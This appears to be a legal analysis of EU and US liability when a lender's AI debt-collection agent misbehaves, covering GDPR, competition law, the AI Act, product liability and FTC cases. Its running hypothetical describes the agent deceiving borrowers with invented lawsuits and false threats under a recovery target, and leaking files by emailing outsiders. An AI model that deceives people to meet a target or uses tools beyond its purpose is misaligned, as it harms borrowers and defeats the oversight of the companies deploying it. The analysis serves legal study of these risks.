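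A vendor that copied the lender's files to train its next product would be using them for its own purposes. Responsibility for the leak is less clear. The lender would argue that the vendor departed from the agreed arrangements because the contract forbids disclosure. The authority could reply that the arrangements also included the agent's permissions, which allowed it to email anyone. The Court did not have to decide what happens when a contract and the technical settings conflict. The lender's argument would be much stronger if the vendor had added the email tool in an update without telling the lender.

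Even if the lender succeeded, the exception would cover only the vendor's processing. An authority could still fine the lender for neglecting its own duties to choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees and to keep the data secure.

In the Lithuanian judgment, the Court also held that using personal data to test an app counts as processing, even if the testers use copies. Replacing names with codes does not change this if someone could still link the records to real people. Invented data and truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, so the lender can test an agent on fictional borrowers without risking a GDPR fine for the trial itself.

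### Employee, processor or outside provider?

EU competition law had attributed conduct to companies in this way for decades. In 1983 the Court held that an authority could fine a company for the acts of anyone authorized to act for it, without showing that its owners or senior managers knew about them. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Court treats employees as part of the undertaking because they work for it and under its direction. A company is therefore liable for its employees' anticompetitive conduct as a matter of course.

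The rule for outsiders comes from *VM Remonts* (2016). A Latvian company wanted help with its bid for a public contract and gave its draft to an outside adviser. Unknown to the company, the same provider was preparing bids for two competitors. According to the law firm Noerr, the provider used the company's prices to set one rival bid 5 percent lower and the other 5 percent lower again. The Court ruled that an independent provider is a separate undertaking, so its acts do not automatically count as the client's. The client is liable only if one of these conditions applies:

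- The provider was in fact working under the client's direction or control.
- The client knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the provider, and intended to contribute to them.
- The client could reasonably have foreseen their anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

Sanchez-Graells's *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour* criticizes the last condition. The Court adapted it from a case in which a company had attended a cartel's meetings and could predict what the other members would do. A client that has never seen its adviser misbehave has no such basis for prediction, so it would be speculation to claim that it should have foreseen the conduct. This objection is fair when the provider is a law firm with a good reputation, but weaker for an AI agent, because the client can test the agent on hundreds of imaginary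 cases before using it.

Advocate General Wathelet, who advised the Court in the case, had proposed a stricter rule that presumed the client liable unless it showed that the provider had gone beyond its assigned functions, and that the client had taken precautions when appointing and monitoring the provider and had responded properly on learning of the conduct. Sanchez-Graells welcomes the Court's refusal to reverse the burden of proof. For AI agents, Wathelet's rule would have had the advantage of making a company's tests of the agent part of its defense.

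Distinguishing the AI agent from the vendor that sells it helps in applying these rules to the lender. *Liability for Anti-Competitive Conduct* (2018), an article on companies' responsibility for their contractors, describes a truly independent contractor as one that has its own legal personality, bears its own financial risk and acts in its own name.

| Category | Defining feature | The agent | The vendor |
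|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Works under the company's direction and forms part of it | The closest match, although it is not a person | No |
| Processor | A person or body that handles personal data for the controller | No, because it is neither | Yes, if the agent runs on its servers |
| Independent provider | Has its own legal personality, financial risk and name | No, on all three counts | Usually |

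Even a very autonomous agent is not independent of the lender in the way an outside provider can be. The law firm Eubelius' *An undertaking is not automatically liable for violations of competition law* (2016) identifies a provider's lack of autonomy as a sign that the client directs or controls it. A provider is autonomous because it runs its own business and can turn work down. The agent can choose how to word a message only because the lender lets it, and the lender can take that freedom away at any time.

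The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, takes a similar view in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under a firm's direction or control, and concludes that the firm remains liable for the prices the algorithm sets. Outside the EU, four British regulators explained how existing law applies to consumers' personal agents in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). An official of one of these regulators says in the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* that businesses remain responsible for their agents' statements and actions.

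### What a company knows through a shared system

If several competing lenders buy the same agent, and the vendor caps the debt reduction it offers borrowers at 20 percent, the lenders may have fixed repayment terms without ever speaking to each other. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring, at a minimum, that a company sharing information with the vendor could reasonably have foreseen that the vendor would pass it on to competitors.

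The Court dealt with a similar arrangement in 2016, in a judgment reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*. Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In August 2009 its administrator sent a notice through the system's internal mail, announcing that the system would cap discounts at 3 percent. The software then applied the cap, although agencies could still give bigger discounts with extra technical steps. The competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in an unlawful practice. Some said they had never received or read the notice.

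The Court held that the presumption of innocence prevents a judge from inferring that the agencies ought to have known the notice's content solely because the administrator sent it. With other objective and consistent evidence, a judge may presume that an agency knew, but the agency can rebut this by proving, for example, that it did not open the notice or opened it much later. An agency that knew and said nothing could be presumed to have joined the scheme. It could rebut that presumption by showing that it had objected clearly to the administrator, reported the scheme to the authorities or consistently given bigger discounts. The technical cap on discounts did not by itself prove that an agency had agreed to the scheme.

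An unread entry in the lender's logs is like an unread notice from Eturas. In a price-fixing case, the lender could defend itself by showing that nobody had opened the log, because collusion requires some form of agreement. In a GDPR case, the same fact would count against the lender as evidence of negligence.

### Why national law still needs a person

Germany has no corporate criminal liability, so its prosecutors seek fines on companies under the Administrative Offences Act. Section 30 applies when a representative or someone else with a senior managerial or supervisory role has committed an offense. The offense must have breached one of the company's duties, enriched the company, or been intended to enrich it.

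The team leader who read the borrowers' complaints is probably too junior to count, but section 130 offers another route. It penalizes a business owner who intentionally or negligently fails to supervise the business, if proper supervision would have prevented a punishable breach of the business's duties or made it harder. When the owner is a company, that duty falls on its managers, and a manager's failure to supervise is itself an offense for which section 30 allows a fine on the company. The fine can reach €10 million if the breach the manager failed to prevent was a crime, and the authorities can exceed that amount to take away the company's profit.

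In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the German government told the CJEU that these provisions allow an "anonymous" fine, imposed without identifying the person who committed the offense. Such a fine still requires that somebody in a responsible position did something wrong. The Berlin court that had referred the case thought section 130 was irrelevant to its question. In its view, proving a failure to supervise is extremely complex and often impossible. Heuking notes that since the CJEU's ruling, German law has followed two systems, one for GDPR fines and another for everything else.

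Section 130 appears to suit cases involving an AI agent, because it concerns what managers failed to do. Managers who never tested the agent and never read a sample of its messages look like poor supervisors. But Section 130 also requires a punishable breach that they failed to prevent, which is harder to establish. If the underlying rule covers negligence, a prosecutor can probably find a careless employee who committed the breach. Fraud requires intent, and no one at the lender had any on the first day of false messages. A prosecutor could argue that the agent's act was a breach under Section 130 even though nobody intended it, but a court might well answer that there is no fraud unless a person intended it. By the fourth week, the team leader may have supplied that intent by choosing to let the messages continue.

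EU legislation that requires countries to punish particular crimes contains the same limit. A standard clause, found for example in the 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, makes a company liable if a person in a leading position commits the offense for the company's benefit. The company is also liable if such a person's lack of supervision or control allowed someone under the company's authority to commit the offense for its benefit. If the lender's agent broke into another company's computer, the lack of supervision might be easy to prove. But on any natural reading, the clause requires a human subordinate to have committed the crime, and the agent is not human.

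These directives set minimum requirements, and some countries go further. In a 2003 case about illegally spread manure, the Dutch Supreme Court held that a company commits an offense when the conduct can reasonably be attributed to it. Judges may consider whether an employee or someone else working for the company acted, whether the conduct was part of its normal business, and whether the company benefited. They may also consider whether the company had power over the conduct and accepted it, which includes failing to take reasonable care to prevent it. Only the first factor involves a human actor, and a court does not need all four. Dutch prosecutors therefore have a better chance of attributing the agent's messages to the lender, though for a crime such as fraud they would still have to prove intent.

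### The false messages to European borrowers

The lender would have little defense against an order to stop the messages, because it would be in breach from the agent's first false one. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from misleading consumers before, during and after a transaction, and in 2017 the Court confirmed that it covers debt collection. In a 2015 case, a Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. The Court held that a single incorrect statement to a single consumer was enough to breach the directive, whether or not the company had meant to mislead him.

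Whether the company also pays a fine depends on the country. In Germany, competitors and consumer associations do most of the enforcement through civil courts, so an agent's misleading message could lead to a court order. German authorities can fine a trader only as part of a coordinated European action against a widespread infringement, and only if the trader acted intentionally or negligently. Italy's competition authority can fine traders for misleading consumers without such an action.

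For the false messages, the EU result is close to the American one, since an order requires no proof of fault but a fine may. For the leak, the lender faces much heavier penalties in the EU, where a first breach can bring a large fine for negligence and not just an order to improve security. The data protection authority would not have to resolve the American dispute over whether to combine what different employees knew, because it could ask whether the lender could have been unaware of what it was doing. A prosecutor who has to prove a purpose to cheat faces much the same problem in Germany as in the United States.

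## How does EU legislation on AI divide duties between developer, vendor and deployer?

The EU's AI Act gives the developer, the vendor and the deployer separate duties, and most of them apply whether or not anything goes wrong. A regulator could fine the vendor for poor testing, or the lender for poor supervision, even if no borrower received a false message. A false message also does not by itself prove that either company broke the Act. The duties that matter most for the lender's agent do not apply until December 2027. Legislators designed them for products with a fixed purpose, so they fit an agent poorly.

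### Why the lender's agent is probably high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems, which include those intended for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score. A credit score often determines whether someone can borrow money, rent a home or get electricity, so a biased system can seriously harm people. The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

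The lender's agent is harder to classify because it scores people who already have a loan. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define a creditworthiness evaluation as an assessment of someone's ability and willingness to pay what they owe, which fits the re-scoring of a late borrower well. But the draft excludes systems that only set prices, and systems that monitor existing loans solely for a lender's internal risk control. The monitoring exclusion does not fit the lender's agent, because the agent uses its scores to decide what to offer each borrower. The agent is probably high-risk if its scores affect whether a borrower gets more time or new credit. A lender that made only holiday loans would have a better argument against that classification, because the draft does not count leisure and travel loans as essential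 services.

The lender could not avoid the classification by splitting the agent into a scoring module and a negotiating module. Under the draft guidelines, components that together influence a decision about a person count as one system, and the Commission applies this to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Having an employee approve each score would not avoid it either. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people, as credit scoring does. The guidelines will not bind the courts even when final.

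### What the vendor must do

The vendor is the provider if it sells the agent under its own name for loan servicing. As provider, it must manage the agent's risks throughout the agent's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must also design the agent so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before release against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. For example, the vendor might set a limit of one case in a thousand for offering different terms to otherwise identical borrowers, then measure how often the agent does so. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system complies, and affix the CE mark, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. For credit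 scoring, the vendor carries out this assessment itself, so no independent expert has to examine the lender's agent before it goes on sale. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor.

The vendor's tests could easily miss the invented lawsuits, the agent's most profitable form of misconduct. When a scoring system also has other purposes, the European Commission would limit the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose. A vendor could read this as permission to check the scores for discrimination and barely look at how the agent negotiates. A regulator could reply that the negotiation depends on the scores and belongs to the same system. The final guidelines ought to settle whether the assessment must cover the negotiation.

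### What the lender must do

*Article 26*, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers such as the lender to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Deployers must monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and make sure the input data they control is relevant to the system's purpose. The lender must also tell borrowers that it uses the agent to make decisions about them.

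Article 26 does not require deployers to test the system. Under Article 27, a lender that deploys a credit-scoring system must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use, including who might be harmed and what the lender would do about it. But the lender could complete that assessment on paper without running the agent. The Act therefore places the duty to test on the vendor, which cannot see the lender's data or permissions.

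The duty to monitor matters more once the agent is running. Under Article 26, the lender could be in breach for failing to look at the agent's logs, whereas in an American case about what the lender knew, logs that no employee had opened would help it. If the lender has reason to think that the agent endangers people's fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the lender must suspend the agent and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. A team leader who read the complaints in the fourth week and left the agent running could put the lender in breach of that duty.

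The lender's duty to report the leak is clearer. The Act defines a serious incident to include a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, and data protection is one of those rights. Once the lender identified the leak, it would have to notify the vendor immediately, and then the authorities. The duty to monitor could be weaker if EU financial services law already regulates the lender's internal governance. Complying with those rules then counts as complying with the duty, and they may not require anyone to read a sample of the agent's messages.

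The Act makes some testing easier. It does not cover laboratory tests before release. A vendor can also work with a prospective customer to test a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market, if the authorities have approved the plan. Such a trial would let the vendor see how its agent behaves with the lender's data and permissions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when synthetic or anonymous data will not work. However, the Omnibus does not give the results protection like the privilege for American lenders' self-tests.

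### What the developer must do

The developer's duties concern the model itself and apply however customers use it. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

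Systemic risks are large-scale harms, so these evaluations are unlikely to show whether the model invents lawsuits when someone gives it a collection target. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 lists harmful manipulation among the risks developers should assess, but the manipulation it describes is mainly aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A vendor can adapt the model without taking over the developer's duties. The Commission suggested in July 2025 that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

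### When the lender becomes the provider

The lender can acquire the vendor's duties through its own decisions. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* makes a deployer or any other third party the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
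- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Sending messages in the lender's name probably does not count as rebranding, because the name is on the message, not the software. The case for rebranding is much stronger if the lender presents the agent to borrowers as its own branded assistant. The lender and the vendor can agree by contract that the vendor will keep performing the provider's duties.

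Expanding what the agent's tools can do is harder to classify. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its assessed purpose. Suppose the vendor assessed an agent that could email only borrowers, and the lender let it email anyone. The lender has probably made a substantial modification, because the change weakens the security that the Act requires. If so, the lender is now the provider of the agent that leaked the files. If the vendor's product came with an unrestricted email tool, the lender did not modify the system by switching the tool on, and the vendor is still responsible for the design.

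*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. That gives deployers a reason to keep their changes small, or make them look small. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a deployer that steers a model with prompts instead of retraining it so that it can argue the system has not changed, even if the effect is the same. A regulator should not accept that argument too readily, because the legal definition of a substantial modification depends on how a change affects compliance and purpose. A new recovery target in a prompt could alter the agent's conduct more than retraining would.

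If the vendor sold a general office agent and the lender decided to score borrowers with it, the lender would usually become the provider because it changed the agent's purpose. But the European Commission would treat a product as high-risk from the start if the vendor markets it for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's advertising promotes those uses. The vendor of an agent that "handles any financial workflow" may therefore already be the provider of a high-risk system, even if its contract excludes credit scoring.

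When the lender takes over as provider, the vendor stops being the provider of that system but must help the lender comply. Under the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. A vendor that knew its agent had invented lawsuits for another customer would have to tell the lender. The vendor has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

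A lender that ignored such a warning would have all of a provider's duties, perhaps without the documents needed to perform them. Another part of Article 25 might still help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The requirement also covers the developer of the underlying model, even if the model is open-source, and has no exception for suppliers that prohibited high-risk uses. Regulators will have to decide whether this requirement overrides the vendor's exemption.

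### Where the Act fits agents badly

The Act assumes that a provider can describe what its product is for and test it for that purpose. An agent, however, chooses its own steps, and its deployer chooses its tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a provider should ask what deployers will do with its agent and which uses are reasonably foreseeable, rather than whether the technology itself is high-risk. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because the lender used the agent exactly as the vendor intended, to collect debts, and the agent found an unlawful way to do it. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse fits this case poorly because it concerns people or other systems using a product outside its purpose. The vendor's general duty to manage risks could still cover the lies, if a court accepts that they threaten borrowers' fundamental rights.

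Agents also change after release. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, emphasizes how often AI systems change. The lender's agent, for example, learned to send more false threats. Changes that a provider plans for in its original assessment, including those from learning, are not substantial modifications, but no vendor would have planned for this one. It is difficult to say who made the modification, since nobody at the lender touched the software. An update by the developer raises a similar problem, because a new version of the model could change how the agent treats borrowers without any action by the vendor or the lender. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modifications.

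Combining several agents also makes the provider harder to identify. Suppose the lender buys a scoring agent from one vendor and a messaging agent from another, and connects them. The draft guidelines would classify the combination as one high-risk system, but they do not specify its provider. The lender seems the best candidate, because a company that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use under its own name is a provider, and only the lender chose this combination. Neither vendor would have assessed the two agents together.

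Even where the Act clearly assigns a duty to a company, that company may lack the means to perform it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who had little practical control, and describes the new duty to cooperate as only a partial remedy. That duty applies only once someone has become a new provider, so it does not help an ordinary deployer. The Omnibus mentions agentic AI only once, in a list of codes for the bodies that independently assess systems, and credit-scoring systems do not need such an assessment.

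### What applies now

The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces most of the amended timetable, which looks like this:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Most of the bans on prohibited practices |
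| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models; developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 |
| August 2, 2026 | The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system; fines on developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, along with Articles 25 and 26 |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices |

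The vendor must design the agent so that borrowers know they are dealing with software, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. This duty also covers agents that are not high-risk.

One of the bans may also cover the false messages. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An invented lawsuit is deceptive, and a borrower who pays the lender instead of the rent because of it could suffer significant harm. The ban applies whether distorting decisions is the system's aim or only its effect, and the Act's preamble says that neither the provider nor the deployer needs to have intended the harm. But a court would have to decide what "purposefully" means when the only purpose was the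 agent's. A regulator could bring this case today, though it would be ambitious.

The high-risk duties may not apply to the lender's agent even after December 2027. A system that was on the market before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterward. If the vendor lawfully sold one copy before then, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment. This gives vendors a reason to release agents early and avoid significant design changes. Avoiding them may be impractical when the underlying model changes every few months, but the rule could still discourage a vendor from redesigning an agent that has started to lie.

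### The fines

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fines. For larger companies, the limit is the higher of the fixed amount and the percentage of worldwide annual revenue. The last column applies the percentages to a company with revenue of €2 billion.

| Breach | Maximum fine | With revenue of €2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibited practice | €35 million or 7 percent | €140 million |
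| Most duties of providers and deployers, including transparency | €15 million or 3 percent | €60 million |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1 percent | €20 million |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 percent | €60 million |

The Omnibus extended the €15 million tier of fines to breaches of the Article 25 duties to cooperate and to make written agreements. Article 99 does not list the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, so national law has to set the penalty for skipping it.

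Small companies face the lower of the two limits instead of the higher. A startup that sells agents and has €2 million in annual revenue could be fined at most €60,000 for failing to test its product, which may well be less than thorough testing would cost. The larger lender faces a much higher maximum for its own breaches, although the Act does not require it to test.

National authorities will enforce most of these rules. For regulated lenders, the enforcer will often be the financial supervisor. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over many agents whose vendor and developer are the same company or part of the same group, but it will not supervise an independent lender that deploys such an agent.

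The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 101* allows fines on developers only for intentional or negligent breaches. Article 99, which covers providers and deployers, does not state that condition but lists intent and negligence among the factors that determine the amount. The GDPR's wording is similar to Article 99's, yet the Court of Justice held that a GDPR fine requires fault. The Court may well read the AI Act the same way, but it has not yet had to decide.

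### Who can claim compensation

The new Product Liability Directive also lets an injured person claim compensation from the companies that make a defective product. It covers products, including software and AI systems, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused a loss, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The vendor would be liable as the manufacturer, and the developer could be liable too if a defect in its model made the agent defective. A lender that substantially modified the agent outside the vendor's control would count as a manufacturer itself.

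A breach of the AI Act could help a claimant, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A vendor with good test records could more easily rebut these presumptions.

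However, the directive covers few of the losses in the lender's case. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. A borrower who developed an anxiety disorder after a false threat might have a claim, but one who only paid money sooner would not, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. It also does not cover a leak of personal data by itself. PocketOS could not have used the directive to recover the cost of its deleted database, because it is a company and used the data for business. The lender cannot use it to recover a regulatory fine, because the lender is also a company and a fine is not one of the listed losses.

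A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over a company's fault by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for purely financial losses therefore depend mostly on national contract and tort law, so a German and an Italian borrower who received the same false message may have to prove different things. Claims over the leak are an exception because the GDPR gives people its own right to compensation.

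## When does US liability reach the vendor or the developer, and can contracts move it?

Most US regulatory rules are written for a particular line of business, so they apply to the company that deals with the public. The Safeguards Rule binds financial institutions, the market access rule binds brokers, and ECOA binds creditors. A company that sells software to a lender is usually none of these. Section 5 covers almost any business, but the FTC has to show that the defendant itself engaged in the deception, and the lender is the one that communicates with the borrower. There is also no general rule that makes a company liable for helping another violate a civil statute. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to assume that such a statute covers people who aid a violation when Congress has not said so.

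An enforcer who wants to reach the vendor or the developer therefore has to find a duty that the company itself owed and broke, and whether it broke one often depends on what it knew. In one version of the lender's case, neither company had any sign that the agent would invent lawsuits. In another, the vendor's trials showed the agent inventing a lawsuit in 2 percent of negotiations when it had a recovery target, the developer's tests showed its model making false threats under similar pressure, and neither company told the lender.

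### Helping someone else break the law

Helping someone commit a crime is itself criminal only if the helper intends to facilitate it. Someone must also have committed the crime, and on the first day of false messages nobody at the lender intended to defraud anyone. Test results would not change either point. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers while knowing that some sold to traffickers. A vendor that sells a flawed agent is in a similar position, since it knows violations will happen but would prefer that they didn't.

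Consumer finance law is stricter. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 prohibits anyone from "knowingly or recklessly" giving substantial assistance to a lender's deceptive practice. The vendor that hid its trial results fits this description well. The developer might too, but a prosecutor would have to show that the developer knew, or recklessly ignored, how the vendor was using the model.

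The same statute is probably the most dangerous federal one for this vendor. It applies its ban on deception directly to "service providers", which include companies that help design or operate a consumer financial service. The ban requires no mental state, so it could cover the vendor even if the vendor had no warning, if a court accepted that hosting a negotiating agent amounts to operating the loan servicing. The definition of "service provider" leaves out companies that sell support services to businesses of all kinds, so it should normally exclude the developer of a general-purpose model. Unlike Section 5, the statute allows civil penalties for a first violation, and state attorneys general can enforce it if the CFPB does not.

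### Capability and knowledge in the Rytr case

Under Section 5, a company that gives others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive the public is itself liable. The doctrine comes from a 1922 case about a manufacturer that falsely labeled its clothing as wool. The shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false, but their customers did not.

In September 2024 the FTC applied this doctrine to Rytr, which sold more than 40 AI writing tools. One tool drafted customer reviews from a few keywords and, the agency alleged, added specific details the user had never supplied. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and a December 2024 order banned it from offering review-writing tools.

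*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) objected that the complaint identified no published review. Ferguson argued that a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses is a means of deception only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use it to deceive. Otherwise, he argued, the makers of pencils and word processors would be liable. He relied on *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a company, knew that the company was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing.

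By December 2025 Ferguson was chair and the FTC had changed its mind, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the doctrine may apply:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
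- The supplier knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

The FTC found that the complaint against Rytr described none of them. It also cited the White House's policy of removing burdens on AI innovation. A future commission could revive the broader theory, but it would have to persuade courts that have required knowledge in similar cases for decades.

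A Rytr subscriber could correct the invented details before posting a review, and the FTC counted producing an editable first draft as a legitimate use. The lender's agent sends its message before anyone can correct it. The agent's vendor therefore looks more like a supplier of deceptive material than Rytr did, although most of what the agent writes is true.

The vendor would probably escape liability under this doctrine if it had no warning. But if it had seen the 2 percent result, it had reason to know that any busy lender using a recovery target would soon deceive somebody. It need not have believed that the lender meant to deceive anyone, because Section 5 does not require intent. The vendor's best reply would be the stricter test at the end of Ferguson's dissent, which requires that the supplier knew it was participating in someone else's violation. The developer has a better defense,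 because its results concern the model alone and it may not know what guardrails the vendor added or what target the lender set.

### What the vendor said about its product

The FTC has a simpler case if the vendor itself made false claims. DoNotPay advertised its subscription chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and no attorney checked the quality of its legal work. In January 2025, the commissioners voted 5–0 to approve a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence. Ferguson had supported the complaint on the same day he dissented in Rytr.

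A state enforcer has applied the same idea to a vendor that sells to businesses. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospitals, over its claim that the software made severe errors less than once in 100,000 summaries. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures.

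If the lender's vendor advertises that its agent "complies with US collection law", it must already have evidence for that claim. A vendor that never tested the agent would therefore be liable even though it had no warning of a problem, and one that had seen the 2 percent result would have made a claim it knew to be doubtful. But a vendor can avoid this liability by promising very little, which doesn't protect borrowers.

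Developers also make claims about their models, and developers that sell directly to consumers are easier to pursue over those claims, as in the state attorneys general's October suits against OpenAI. A developer whose model reaches borrowers only through a vendor's product has usually made no claims to them.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

Some statutes cover a company's legal agents as well as the company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

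Federal laws against employment discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor is such an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She found that the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision to reject applicants. By contrast, a spreadsheet's maker is not an agent when an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and reject the older ones.

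Lin also asked what would happen if a vendor secretly designed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not have intended to discriminate, and nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

Workday's knowledge had little effect on the claims that survived. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claim because awareness of a tool's unequal effects is not intent. She also dismissed a California aiding-and-abetting claim, partly because Mobley had not alleged that Workday knew its customers were discriminating. The remaining federal claims concerned disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a protected group regardless of anyone's purpose, and a vendor can be liable for that even if no one warned it.

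In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on a preliminary basis as a nationwide collective action. Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* explains that she saw a "unified policy" in the use of Workday's AI recommendations to score or screen applicants. She has since allowed people outside California to bring claims under that state's law, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

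More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse to certify the other claims as class actions. It argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those who joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She has not decided whether the software discriminated or whether the evidence shows that Workday was an agent.

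### Does the Workday reasoning apply to lending?

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends Lin's ruling as ordinary agency law. The main difficulty is that an agent normally acts under its principal's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang replies that a right to control is enough even if nobody exercises it, and that employers can reconfigure the features, override a result or cancel the contract. This argument is too broad, because almost any customer can cancel a contract. Chang's other test is more useful. Under it, a vendor is an agent to the extent that its software makes the decisions in practice, including when recruiters almost never override its recommendations. The publisher of a freely downloadable model would not be an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

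The theory works only under a statute that covers agents. Section 5 does not, so the FTC could not use *Mobley* to hold the vendor liable for the false messages. The theory fits lending discrimination better, because Regulation B defines a creditor as anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions, including setting the terms. A vendor whose AI agent decides which borrowers get more time might qualify for much the same reason that Workday might be an employer.

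Unlike *Mobley*, Regulation B shields a company from liability for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before it became involved in the transaction. If the agent offered worse terms to Hispanic borrowers and the vendor had no warning, the vendor could use this defense, though the FTC might argue that the vendor itself committed the violation through its software. The vendor would lose the defense if it had test results showing the disparity. The developer would rarely be a creditor, since it does not set anyone's credit terms.

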